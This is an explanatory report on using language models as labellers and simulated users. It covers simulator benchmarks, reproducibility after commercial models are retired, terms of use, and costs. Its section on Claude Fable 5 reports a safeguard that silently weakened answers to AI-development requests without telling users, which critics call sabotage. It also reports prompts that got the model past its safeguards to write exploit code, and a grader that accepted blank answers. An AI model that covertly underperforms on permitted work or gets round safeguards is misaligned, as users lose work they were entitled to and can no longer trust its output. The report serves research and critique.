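| Simulated user | SOUL-Index (23 tests of imitating people) | Match with real users, *RealUserSim* test | Judge's accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 65.7 | 94.0% | 38.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 80.6% | 42.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.1 | 76.5% | 48.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 67.2% | 46.7 points |

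In the last column, lower is better. A score of 38.7 points above guessing means the judge still spotted the simulated user about 89% of the time. The lead on the SOUL-Index is small, and MIMESIS was trained on the same 23 kinds of task. On the τ-bench index, another small trained simulator, Osim-8B, scored just as well, at 80.4.

MIMESIS can also exaggerate. One τ-bench customer is reluctant to share personal information. The human participant playing this role asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked to be transferred. Training on real behaviour had not removed the exaggeration that *RealUserSim* found with prompting.

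Both agents improved with training, but the one trained with MIMESIS-9B did better than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine unfamiliar simulated users. In the paper's detailed results, the untrained agent averaged 18.5, compared with 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS-9B. Training with GPT-5.5 therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that training with MIMESIS-9B did.

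The advantage also varied by task. Averaged over the nine test users, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 20.5 on the FunctionGym task and the other agent scored 6.3. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, they scored 15.6 and 14.1 respectively. The nine results are not fully independent, because every test user interacted with the same two agents.

### Replacing real users' messages with generated ones

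Collecting human conversations is the hardest part of this recipe. The Stanford researchers behind HumanLM first tried having a language model write the conversations instead, but they gave this up for reasons Wu and Khatua describe in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*

A model trained to reply to Reddit posts was rewarded for how closely its reply resembled the one in the data. With the same algorithm and computing power, the reward rose steadily in training on 10,000 generated replies but barely moved on about 10,000 real ones.

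To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured the probability that Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither dataset, assigned to each kind of reply. Replies by GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen's own. Real replies were less probable and far more varied. Some people mocked the post or changed the subject to how Reddit works, while the generated replies agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons. A model trained to match generated replies mostly learns to write as language models already do.

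This was one method with one measure of similarity. Wu and Khatua suggest that more varied prompts or a small set of real examples might make generated data more useful. But a developer who tested only on generated data would have thought the method worked.

### What it costs

Public chat logs are free, but much of their content is unusable. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* began with a million WildChat conversations and kept 135,901 after removing toxic, non-English and repetitive ones. WildChat's users also appear to be younger and better educated than the general public, so they may not represent an airline's customers well.

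A company's own conversations fit its product better, but the company must protect its users' privacy. Ash's users had agreed to research use of their data, scripts removed names and contact details, and a university ethics board approved the study. The DIAL team published its code but not the transcripts, which are too sensitive, so other researchers can reuse the method but can't rebuild the same simulator.

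Commercial models still do much of the annotation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 238,636 descriptions of what WildChat users seemed to think of the assistant's replies. MIMESIS used one GPT-5.6 request per conversation to find difficult behaviour, and its reinforcement learning required scores for up to 256,000 attempts. At one cent per score, that would cost up to $2,560, though scoring long conversations would cost more. The paper doesn't give a total for API fees.

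The first stage of MIMESIS took 4.8 days on 32 GPUs, or about 3,700 GPU-hours. That is about 30 times what Suh and colleagues needed for their fine-tuned simulator. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the first stage would cost about $7,400, compared with $240 for their simulator. The second stage took 6 GPU-hours. For the third, the paper lists 16 GPUs and 500 training steps but no running time.

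The developer can recover some of this cost later if the trained simulator also rates the assistant's replies, because that removes the need for a separate grader. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, this cut the computing for an assistant's training run by more than half.

Staff time is harder to estimate. Wu and Khatua spent about a month on generated data before abandoning it, while *RealUserSim* and *MIMESIS* report no figure for labour. Testing with people adds to the cost. Meshi and Goldman (2026) call it the "gold standard" in *ConvApparel*, but too expensive for continuous use. A developer who trains and stores a simulator can at least be sure that the model won't change after the test.

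## Repeating published studies after commercial models change or are withdrawn

When a company changes a commercial model or stops serving it, studies that used the model become hard or impossible to repeat. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to rerun published software engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, 2025). They got only five to run and fully reproduced none.

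### Five studies out of 69

The team began with 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024 that reported experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The researchers tried to use these 18 sets of materials and found 13 unusable.

The researchers ran the remaining five studies, or parts of them, up to 30 times each. Four cost $30 to $40 for all 30 runs. The fifth cost about $30 per run, so they stopped after 15 to stay within their limit of $500 per study. They used the repeated runs to calculate a 95% range for each result, and counted the published figure as reproduced if it fell within that range.

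| What the study tested | Runs | Published figures inside the range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code into other programming languages | 15 | 0 of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | 30 | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | 30 | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | 30 | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing computer logs | 30 | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

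Even with an identical model and code, about 5% of published figures would fall outside their ranges by chance, or one or two of the 32 in the log study. Seven actually fell outside, most by a small margin. For example, one published score was 0.857, while the lowest score in the reruns was 0.862.

The code-summarising study replicated much less well, because its main conclusion changed. The original paper proposed adding certain information about the code to the prompt to improve the summaries. In the reruns, this still slightly improved summaries of Java code but made those of Python and PHP code worse.

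### Why the results changed

The most common obstacle to repeating the studies was missing material. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to use. Eight identified the model only by a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 more promising papers, withdrawn models affected five, but only one of the 13 failures was caused entirely by discontinued services. The other 12 papers had missing scripts, conflicting software versions or similar faults, and would probably have failed with an open-weight model too.

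The Association for Computing Machinery awards a badge to papers whose code and data others can reuse, but a year later about half of the papers with this badge no longer met its requirements. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, reviewed 640 papers and also found that badges often show that materials exist without guaranteeing that they run.

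Results also vary between runs because a language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. If a labeller gives "billing" a probability of 60% and "delivery" 40%, two runs will agree on the label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In the study of security flaws, precision (the share of flagged programs that had a flaw) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs with the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A paper that reported one run could have published any figure in that range.

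Researchers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Only 29 of the 85 papers reported the temperature they used. Providers may also remove the setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings the company removed from its API in October 2026. An old script that sets the temperature now gets an error from the new API version.

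Random variation can't explain the gap between the code-translation study's published result and the reruns. The study reported a 79.9% success rate for Python programs, but none of the 15 reruns exceeded 56%. If the published figure had come from the same process as the reruns, it would have had a one-in-16 chance of being the highest of the 16 results, and almost no chance of exceeding the others by about 24 points.

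A change in the model is one possible reason, but the paper also didn't state which version of GPT-4 it had used, and Angermeir and colleagues had to rebuild the software for running the translated programs. They couldn't test OpenAI's claim that a dated version stays the same, because too few of the original studies had named one. To distinguish a change in the model from random variation, researchers need to run the same dated version repeatedly, both at the time of the study and later.

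A model's withdrawal is easier to identify than a change to it. OpenAI's Codex models, trained on public code, were popular in research on programming until the company withdrew them from its API in March 2023. Most of the experiments in the code-summarising study, including those that measured how much each addition to the prompt helped, used one of these models, code-davinci-002. Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only the experiments that used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

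Four of the five reruns can no longer be repeated on their original models either, because they used gpt-4-0613 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, both of which OpenAI shut down in October 2026.

### How quickly companies retire the models

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted how many medical and biological papers face this problem. They searched abstracts published from 2022 to early 2026 for language model names, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. These models appeared 8,931 times in 5,242 papers, since one paper can use several. Commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no version researchers can track.

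In 41.6% of the mentions, the company had either retired the model before the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. Only 2.9% of all mentions were of a model that had already been retired, but a third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. The count leaves out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose studies are even harder to repeat.

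Wolfrath and colleagues looked up the shutdown dates in July 2026, when many were still to come. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1, and the shutdown went ahead. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported the end of older GPT-4 and o1 versions in *Fim de uma era*, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long companies support their software, lists all four models as ended. These four models account for 3,920 (44%) of the mentions.

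OpenAI is also due to retire GPT-5, which at least 170 of the papers used, on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues checked, but in October OpenAI announced that it would retire both on 14 January 2027. By then, these seven models alone will make up 62% of the mentions, so the 41.6% figure is already too low.

OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4o's withdrawal, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. A company can therefore withdraw a model while a journal is still reviewing a paper that used it, and the researchers then can't run any extra tests the reviewers request.

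The date a researcher loses access to a model also depends on which service they used. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, and OpenAI offers some customers paid access after a model's shutdown date. A large company may therefore still be able to use a model after a university team has lost access.

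Several of the experiments described earlier depend on models that have gone or soon will. The dates in this table apply to the companies' own APIs:

| Model | What it did | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Played τ-bench customers | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Played τ-bench customers | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Scored the complaint conversations of Ng and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
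| GPT-4o | Labelled texts in the 37 social science tasks | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Played both customer and agent in *τ²-Bench* | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | Played customers and rated the agent in the test with 451 people | 1 April 2027 |

Seshadri and colleagues compared four simulated users with GPT-4o as the agent. From mid-January, GPT-4o and all the simulated users except the open-weight Kimi-K2-Thinking will be unavailable. Wolfrath and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the labeller to find model names in the abstracts, so nobody will be able to repeat their count exactly either.

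When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of it. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't start new fine-tuning through its self-service platform. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained about losing fine-tuned models that many had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adapting. Another expected to switch to open-weight models or other companies' models rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

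### Versions, hidden parts and withheld information

A commercial model can cause problems for research even while it is available. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe three in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*

Results from one version of a commercial model may not hold for the next. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their scores on the test changed by as much as 60%.

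Replacing the model used to label data can change the results even when the data haven't changed. Suppose a company labels its 2025 complaints with GPT-4o and its 2026 complaints with the replacement, and the share labelled as billing rises from 20% to 26%. If the new model labels 25% of the 2025 complaints as billing, five of the six percentage points come from the change of model.

Changing the model that simulates the user can make an unchanged agent appear to improve. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the same agent's success rate was nine points higher with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the customer than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who always tested with the latest version could have reported the difference as an improvement in the agent.

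The text a customer receives also may not come from the language model alone. The company can add hidden instructions, filters, web searches or other software, so researchers can't tell which part caused a result. If a filter blocks the most violent posts, for example, a labeller will return no label for the texts that a study of violent language most needs. A simulated user's politeness might come from the model's training or from a hidden instruction to be courteous. Hidden instructions are best known from chat products such as ChatGPT. Developers who use the API usually have more control, but the API can have undisclosed parts too.

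Michaelov and colleagues also object that companies withhold information that researchers need, especially the probabilities the model calculates. A labeller returns "billing" whether it gives that label a probability of 51% or 99%. Researchers could use the probabilities to identify doubtful cases and send them to a person. When companies withhold them, researchers have to estimate them by repeating each request and counting the answers. If the true probability for a text were 60%, twenty requests would estimate it only to within about 21 percentage points either way. The model's stated confidence is no substitute, because it may not match the probabilities the model calculated.

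Some APIs return probabilities for text the model wrote. To test a simulated user, however, researchers may want the probability the model assigns to a message written by a real customer. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current commercial model that provides probabilities for arbitrary text. The perplexity scores for UserLM-style models depended on such probabilities.

### Which claims survive

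Some claims, such as that a model did something at least once, remain sound without access to the model. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, used as a grader, accepted a blank space as the solution to mathematics problems. Anthropic retired the model in June 2026. The finding remains true, but it doesn't show whether the replacement has the same flaw.

A claim can also be verified after a model changes or is withdrawn if others can check the output itself. The correctness of a mathematical proof, for example, doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Labels can be checked almost as well when people have labelled a random sample of the same texts. Anyone with both sets of labels can then apply the correction from the manifesto example and recalculate the difference between the parties, without running the labeller again.

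A claim that GPT-4o is a 90% accurate labeller, or that one agent outperforms another with GPT-4o as the simulated customer, is about the model as well as the data. Michaelov and colleagues accept such claims for commercial models "only in principle", if the company keeps old versions available and gives assurances that they don't change. They know of no company that does both. Researchers can't test claims about how a commercial model works internally, because that requires access to its weights or activations.

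Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use open-weight models whenever possible and not to choose a commercial model just because its reported scores are higher. This advice is sensible for research about models but too strict for labelling, where researchers can test models against human labels from their own texts and may find that a commercial model makes fewer mistakes. The better labels may then be worth having even if nobody can produce more of them later.

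### What to record and keep

The simplest precaution is to request a dated version of the model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and report it. The plain name "gpt-4o" has pointed to different versions at different times. Ten of the 18 promising papers in Angermeir and colleagues' sample didn't specify the dated version in their code. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require this information, as they require batch numbers for drugs. Using a dated name guards against an unannounced switch, but it doesn't delay the version's retirement.

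Researchers should also keep the prompts, settings and outputs in their own files. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, along with its platform for running tests and graders. Lost outputs are difficult to recover from other people. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's developer forum for saved outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the company had withdrawn two years earlier, and a month later nobody had replied.

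Saved outputs are more useful for a labeller than for a simulated user:

| What a later researcher wants to do | With saved labels | With saved conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the published result | Yes | Yes |
| Check the original judgements | Yes, by having people label the same texts | Yes, by having people grade the same conversations |
| Measure the effect of switching models | Yes, by relabelling the old texts with the new model | Only if the old agent still runs |
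| Extend the study | No, new texts need a labeller | No, a new agent needs a customer who can answer it |

Because the texts in a dataset don't change, a file with 10,000 complaints and their labels contains everything the labeller contributed to the result. If the researcher releases this file, others can correct the labels, group the complaints differently or test another statistical method. If customer data must stay private, the labels alone are of limited use.

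A simulated user's messages depend on what the agent says. Suppose a new agent's message is close enough to the old agent's for the saved reply to fit 80% of the time. Over eight turns, the chance that every saved reply still fits is

0.80⁸ = 17%

In the other 83% of conversations, the saved customer eventually answers a question that the new agent didn't ask, which can seriously distort the test. For example, if the old agent offered a refund to a credit card and the new one offers a voucher, the saved reply "yes, go ahead" would accept a voucher the customer never agreed to.

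Researchers can still measure how politely the customers wrote in the saved conversations, give the conversations to a new grader, or have a new agent write a single reply to each saved history, as in WildBench. If the company's terms allow it, they can also fine-tune an open-weight model on the customer's side of the conversations, though the resulting model would only approximate the original simulator.

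A developer who wants to test new agents under the same conditions has to preserve the simulator. Developers can do this with an open-weight model, but only if they can pay for the machines to run it. They should store the weights, because the publisher may replace or remove them, and record the software and hardware, which can also affect the output.

When a study relies mainly on a commercial model, a second run with an open-weight model gives later researchers something they can repeat. About half of the 85 software engineering papers had no such comparison. The second run also shows whether the conclusion depends on the model. If both models label one party's manifesto as further to the right, the finding no longer depends solely on a model that may be withdrawn, although both could share a bias that only human labels would reveal. If they disagree, as some of the eight open-weight models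 did on Russian television news, readers can see that the original finding was fragile while there is still time to investigate it. The second run doesn't make the commercial result itself reproducible. Four of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran had compared several models, and three of those four could not be reproduced.

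## Who may use the models: the Claude Fable 5 restrictions of June 2026

Researchers can lose access to a commercial model long before the company retires it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with a safeguard that weakened some answers to AI developers without notice. Three days later, a US government order led the company to withdraw the model from all customers. Anthropic's terms of use, which limit what customers may train on Claude's output, matter more for labelling and simulated users than either event.

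### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

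Requests about developing frontier models, the most capable language models, got different treatment. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the relevant passage from the model's 319-page system card, a report on its safety and testing. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It covered work such as building the software for a model's first stage of training, or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

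- changing the prompt before the model processes it
- steering the model's activations, as Jeong and colleagues did to make a model sound more like a user
- adding a small set of trained weights, as LoRA does

Researchers objected within hours. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic announced late on Wednesday 10 June that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card the next day, but kept the restriction.

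According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus now answers in the web interface and apps, with a notice naming the model, while in the standard API Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer has opted in to an automatic fallback. One possible reason is "frontier_llm", and Anthropic warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger it. The same safeguard applied to Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and Anthropic also lists it for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic charges customers for these refusals even if the model has written nothing, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

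### What a silently weakened answer does to an experiment

A researcher who asks a model to program a new training method, and then gets poor results, needs to know whether the method is bad or the safeguard weakened the code. Suppose half of the researcher's ideas are good. With the model at full strength, experiments succeed for 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. With the model weakened, they succeed for only 30% of good ideas and still 10% of bad ones. After one failure, the probability that the idea was good is

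- at full strength: 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%
- weakened: 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 44%

A researcher who doesn't know about the weakening would abandon an idea that has almost an even chance of being good. Repeating the experiment makes the mistake worse, because the same request will probably trigger the safeguard again. After two failures, a researcher who treats them as independent would put the probability that the idea is good at 5%, when it is really 38%.

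A silent safeguard can also distort tests of the model itself, a concern critics raised, according to Understanding AI. Suppose a test has 1,000 programming tasks, 200 of them about training large models. If the model normally solves 80% of each kind of task, but the safeguard lowers that to 50% on those 200, its overall score falls from 80% to 74%. A researcher unaware of the safeguard would probably conclude that the model is bad at machine learning.

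Complaints about the safeguard are hard to verify. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models on GPUs. The firm could judge that the answers were poor, but it couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the safeguard was the cause.

Visible limits let researchers count the affected requests and report them separately. Leaving those requests out still changes what a test measures, because they are mostly of one kind. Automatic fallback mixes answers from two models in one dataset. The API records the switch, but researchers have to save that record. Blocking the request is safer for an experiment, because a missing answer is easier to notice than one from another model.

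The complaints in these reports concern AI research and development, not labelling or simulated users. Labelling a parcel complaint has little in common with the work Anthropic was trying to limit. But some of the other safeguards were broad enough to affect ordinary questions. The day after the launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 when Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" Anyone labelling medical texts with Fable 5 that week would have had good reason to check which model had answered.

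### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic was mainly concerned that its models could help other companies build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was, but that recent models had become able to speed up their own development.

Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, but the company wanted a technical limit that would also stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It had some reason to expect violations. In February, it had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

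Anthropic hid the safeguard so that it could release the model sooner, according to its apology, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so making one robust enough takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false alarms. In the original system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also predicted that the safeguard would have minimal effects on anything except frontier development.

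Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still be heavily affected. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests, or about 3% if they were heavier users and sent 1% of traffic.

### The critics' objections

Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who wrote the reinforcement learning textbook cited earlier, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible limits on cybersecurity and biology, and asked why AI research did not get the same treatment. Lambert also argued that the few people affected matter because they include researchers outside the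 largest companies who help the public understand AI. Lambert later praised the quick reversal but said it had not fully restored trust.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Lambert also saw the safeguard as more about protecting a competitive position than about safety. The policy did serve Anthropic's commercial interests, but the safety concern could still be valid, and the company could have had both motives.

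Making the safeguard visible does not answer an objection from Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI. Howard pointed out that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier keeps advancing and power becomes more concentrated. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Howard proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier work, but everyone else should have access. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but another company could use the model to build a better one. The complaint about unequal access is still sound, because Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively even before its release.

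Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on developing an AI scientist, warned that the limits could hold back AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Anthropic says in its revised system card that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Outsiders can at least test this claim now that refusals are visible. Willison wanted Anthropic to go further and drop this category of refusals.

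### Withdrawal and return

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for everyone late that evening. Its other models remained available.

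The government feared that hostile users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. This is one side's account, but Anthropic named the models, so others can test them while they remain available. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that withdrawing models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

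The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the same coding test could give different results in July than in early June, even though the model had the same name.

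Fable 5 was on the market for less than four days before it became unavailable for nearly three weeks. Customers got no notice, although Anthropic gives notice when it retires a model. A developer using Fable 5 as a grader in reinforcement learning would have had to stop the run or switch to another grader, which would have changed the reward partway through. The risk extends to other companies' models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

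### Country, nationality and vetted access

Companies can restrict a model by country or by the user's identity. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but The Next Web reports that developers there buy access through resellers, sometimes for as little as a tenth of the list price. These buyers have to trust the reseller about which model is answering, so the service is a poor basis for an experiment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Fable 5's classifiers might make it nearly impossible for Chinese developers to use the model to speed up their own model development. The classifiers screen requests by topic rather than by the user's country, so a proxy in another country doesn't get round them.

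Nationality is harder to check than location. Everyone in a university laboratory may send requests through the same API key. Under the June order, a foreign student in Boston could not have used Fable 5, while an American in the same room could. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell such users apart in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With such controls, a laboratory with foreign members would have to manage access person by person.

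Vetting can also give some researchers more access than the public has. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company relaxes its biology safeguards for people and organisations that pass its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests about subjects such as virology and toxicology still fell back to Opus 5. The company also planned to relax its cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users through a Cyber Verification Program. Neither programme covers machine learning research, so a university team studying how to train language models can't use them to avoid the frontier development safeguard.

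Privacy rules may exclude other teams. Anthropic keeps all data sent to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days to detect attacks and reduce false alarms. It promises not to train new models on this data. If an ethics board or a contract with patients forbids storing conversations externally, researchers can't send them to these models, even for labelling.

### What customers may train on Claude's output

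Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that customers own Claude's output but may not use it to train models that compete with Anthropic's. It allows specialised tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, sorting content and extracting information. Prohibited uses include training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation.

The page gives two reasons for the restriction. The first is that models trained on Claude's output don't inherit its safety measures, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use those models. The second is that the company doesn't want customers to use its service to build direct competitors.

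Applied to labelling, grading and simulated users, the rules seem to work out as follows:

| Use of Claude's output | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a sentiment classifier | Allowed | The page lists sentiment analysis tools |
| Scores as the reward for a general chatbot | Prohibited | The scores are outputs that train a competing model |
| A simulated user's messages in a general chatbot's training | Probably prohibited | The chatbot learns from the messages but does not copy them |
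| Scores or messages for an assistant that handles only parcel complaints | Unclear | The assistant writes free text but may not compete with Claude |

Even the first row is somewhat uncertain, because the page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", and training a classifier on Claude's labels uses them that way. The prohibition presumably applies only to competing models, since otherwise it would rule out the classifiers that the page allows. The page also says that customers need written permission to train or develop AI models with Anthropic's services, so a company that plans to sell its classifier would be wise to ask for it.

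The wording matters especially for simulated users. If a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model on messages Claude wrote while playing a customer, those messages become training targets, and the resulting simulator writes open-ended text. Anthropic might prohibit this even though hardly anyone would buy such a simulator instead of Claude. The developer would then need permission to rebuild a retired Claude simulator from saved conversations.

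### How OpenAI's and Google's rules differ

Other rules limit which texts researchers can label and for what purpose. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the usage policies of five companies as of November 2025. Anthropic's were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's. Google's were brief and broad, and researchers had to work out which of several documents applied to them.

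Several of the rules affect common labelling tasks. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A classifier that sorts product reviews into positive and negative is probably acceptable, but one that tells a call centre which customers are angry might not be. OpenAI prohibited classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including inferring sensitive attributes. Judging the political leaning of a single tweet, one of the 37 social science tasks, classifies only a text, but combining the labels for all of one person's tweets comes much closer to profiling that person. OpenAI also required its approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it.

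Google's policy prohibited impersonating someone to mislead people, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had rules against passing a chatbot off as human. A simulated customer that talks only to another program deceives nobody, but a psychology experiment whose participants believe they are talking to a person is harder to reconcile with these rules.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including research on sensitive topics. Universities already have similar licences for commercial software and datasets. The addendum would settle many of the unclear cases, but the companies would also need to adjust their classifiers, which can block a request even when the contract allows it.

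### Whether companies can enforce these terms

Legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US courts would uphold many of these restrictions. They argue that copyright largely doesn't protect a model's outputs or weights, so it is unclear what the company is licensing. A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override such claims when they restrict the use of material that copyright doesn't protect. Laws against computer fraud and against bypassing copy protection offer only limited help.

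Bans on using a model to train competitors are probably even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, because they also restrict competition. When Henderson and Lemley wrote their article, no company had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley see good reasons for leaving many of the terms unenforceable, because the terms discourage honest research and give companies something like a copyright that the law doesn't grant. They concede that this would leave companies with fewer ways to stop harmful uses, and they would prefer legislation that separates good uses from bad ones.

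This gives developers little protection, because a company can cut off a labeller or a simulated user without going to court, by closing the account or using a classifier to block the requests. A developer might win a lawsuit over labels that Claude has already produced, but would still need another model to label the next batch.

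## Who can afford it: a commercial service against a model run locally

A developer who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever a company later decides. Whether this saves money depends on how many texts need labels, how often the developer repeats the work and whether people have already labelled enough examples for fine-tuning. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares the options for political scientists.

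### Nine models on one task

The models read short descriptions of terrorist attacks and assigned each to one or more of nine categories, such as bombing or kidnapping. The descriptions come from the Global Terrorism Database, where human coders had already classified more than 200,000 attacks.

ConfliBERT is a small model that its developers first trained on texts about armed conflict. Meher made Confli-mBERT by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a free general-purpose model, on 170,623 attacks from before 2017. ConflLlama is a larger model, also fine-tuned for this kind of work. The other six models received only a prompt. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 later attacks and the cost of classifying 170,623 attacks.

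| Model | How it was used | Accuracy | Cost |
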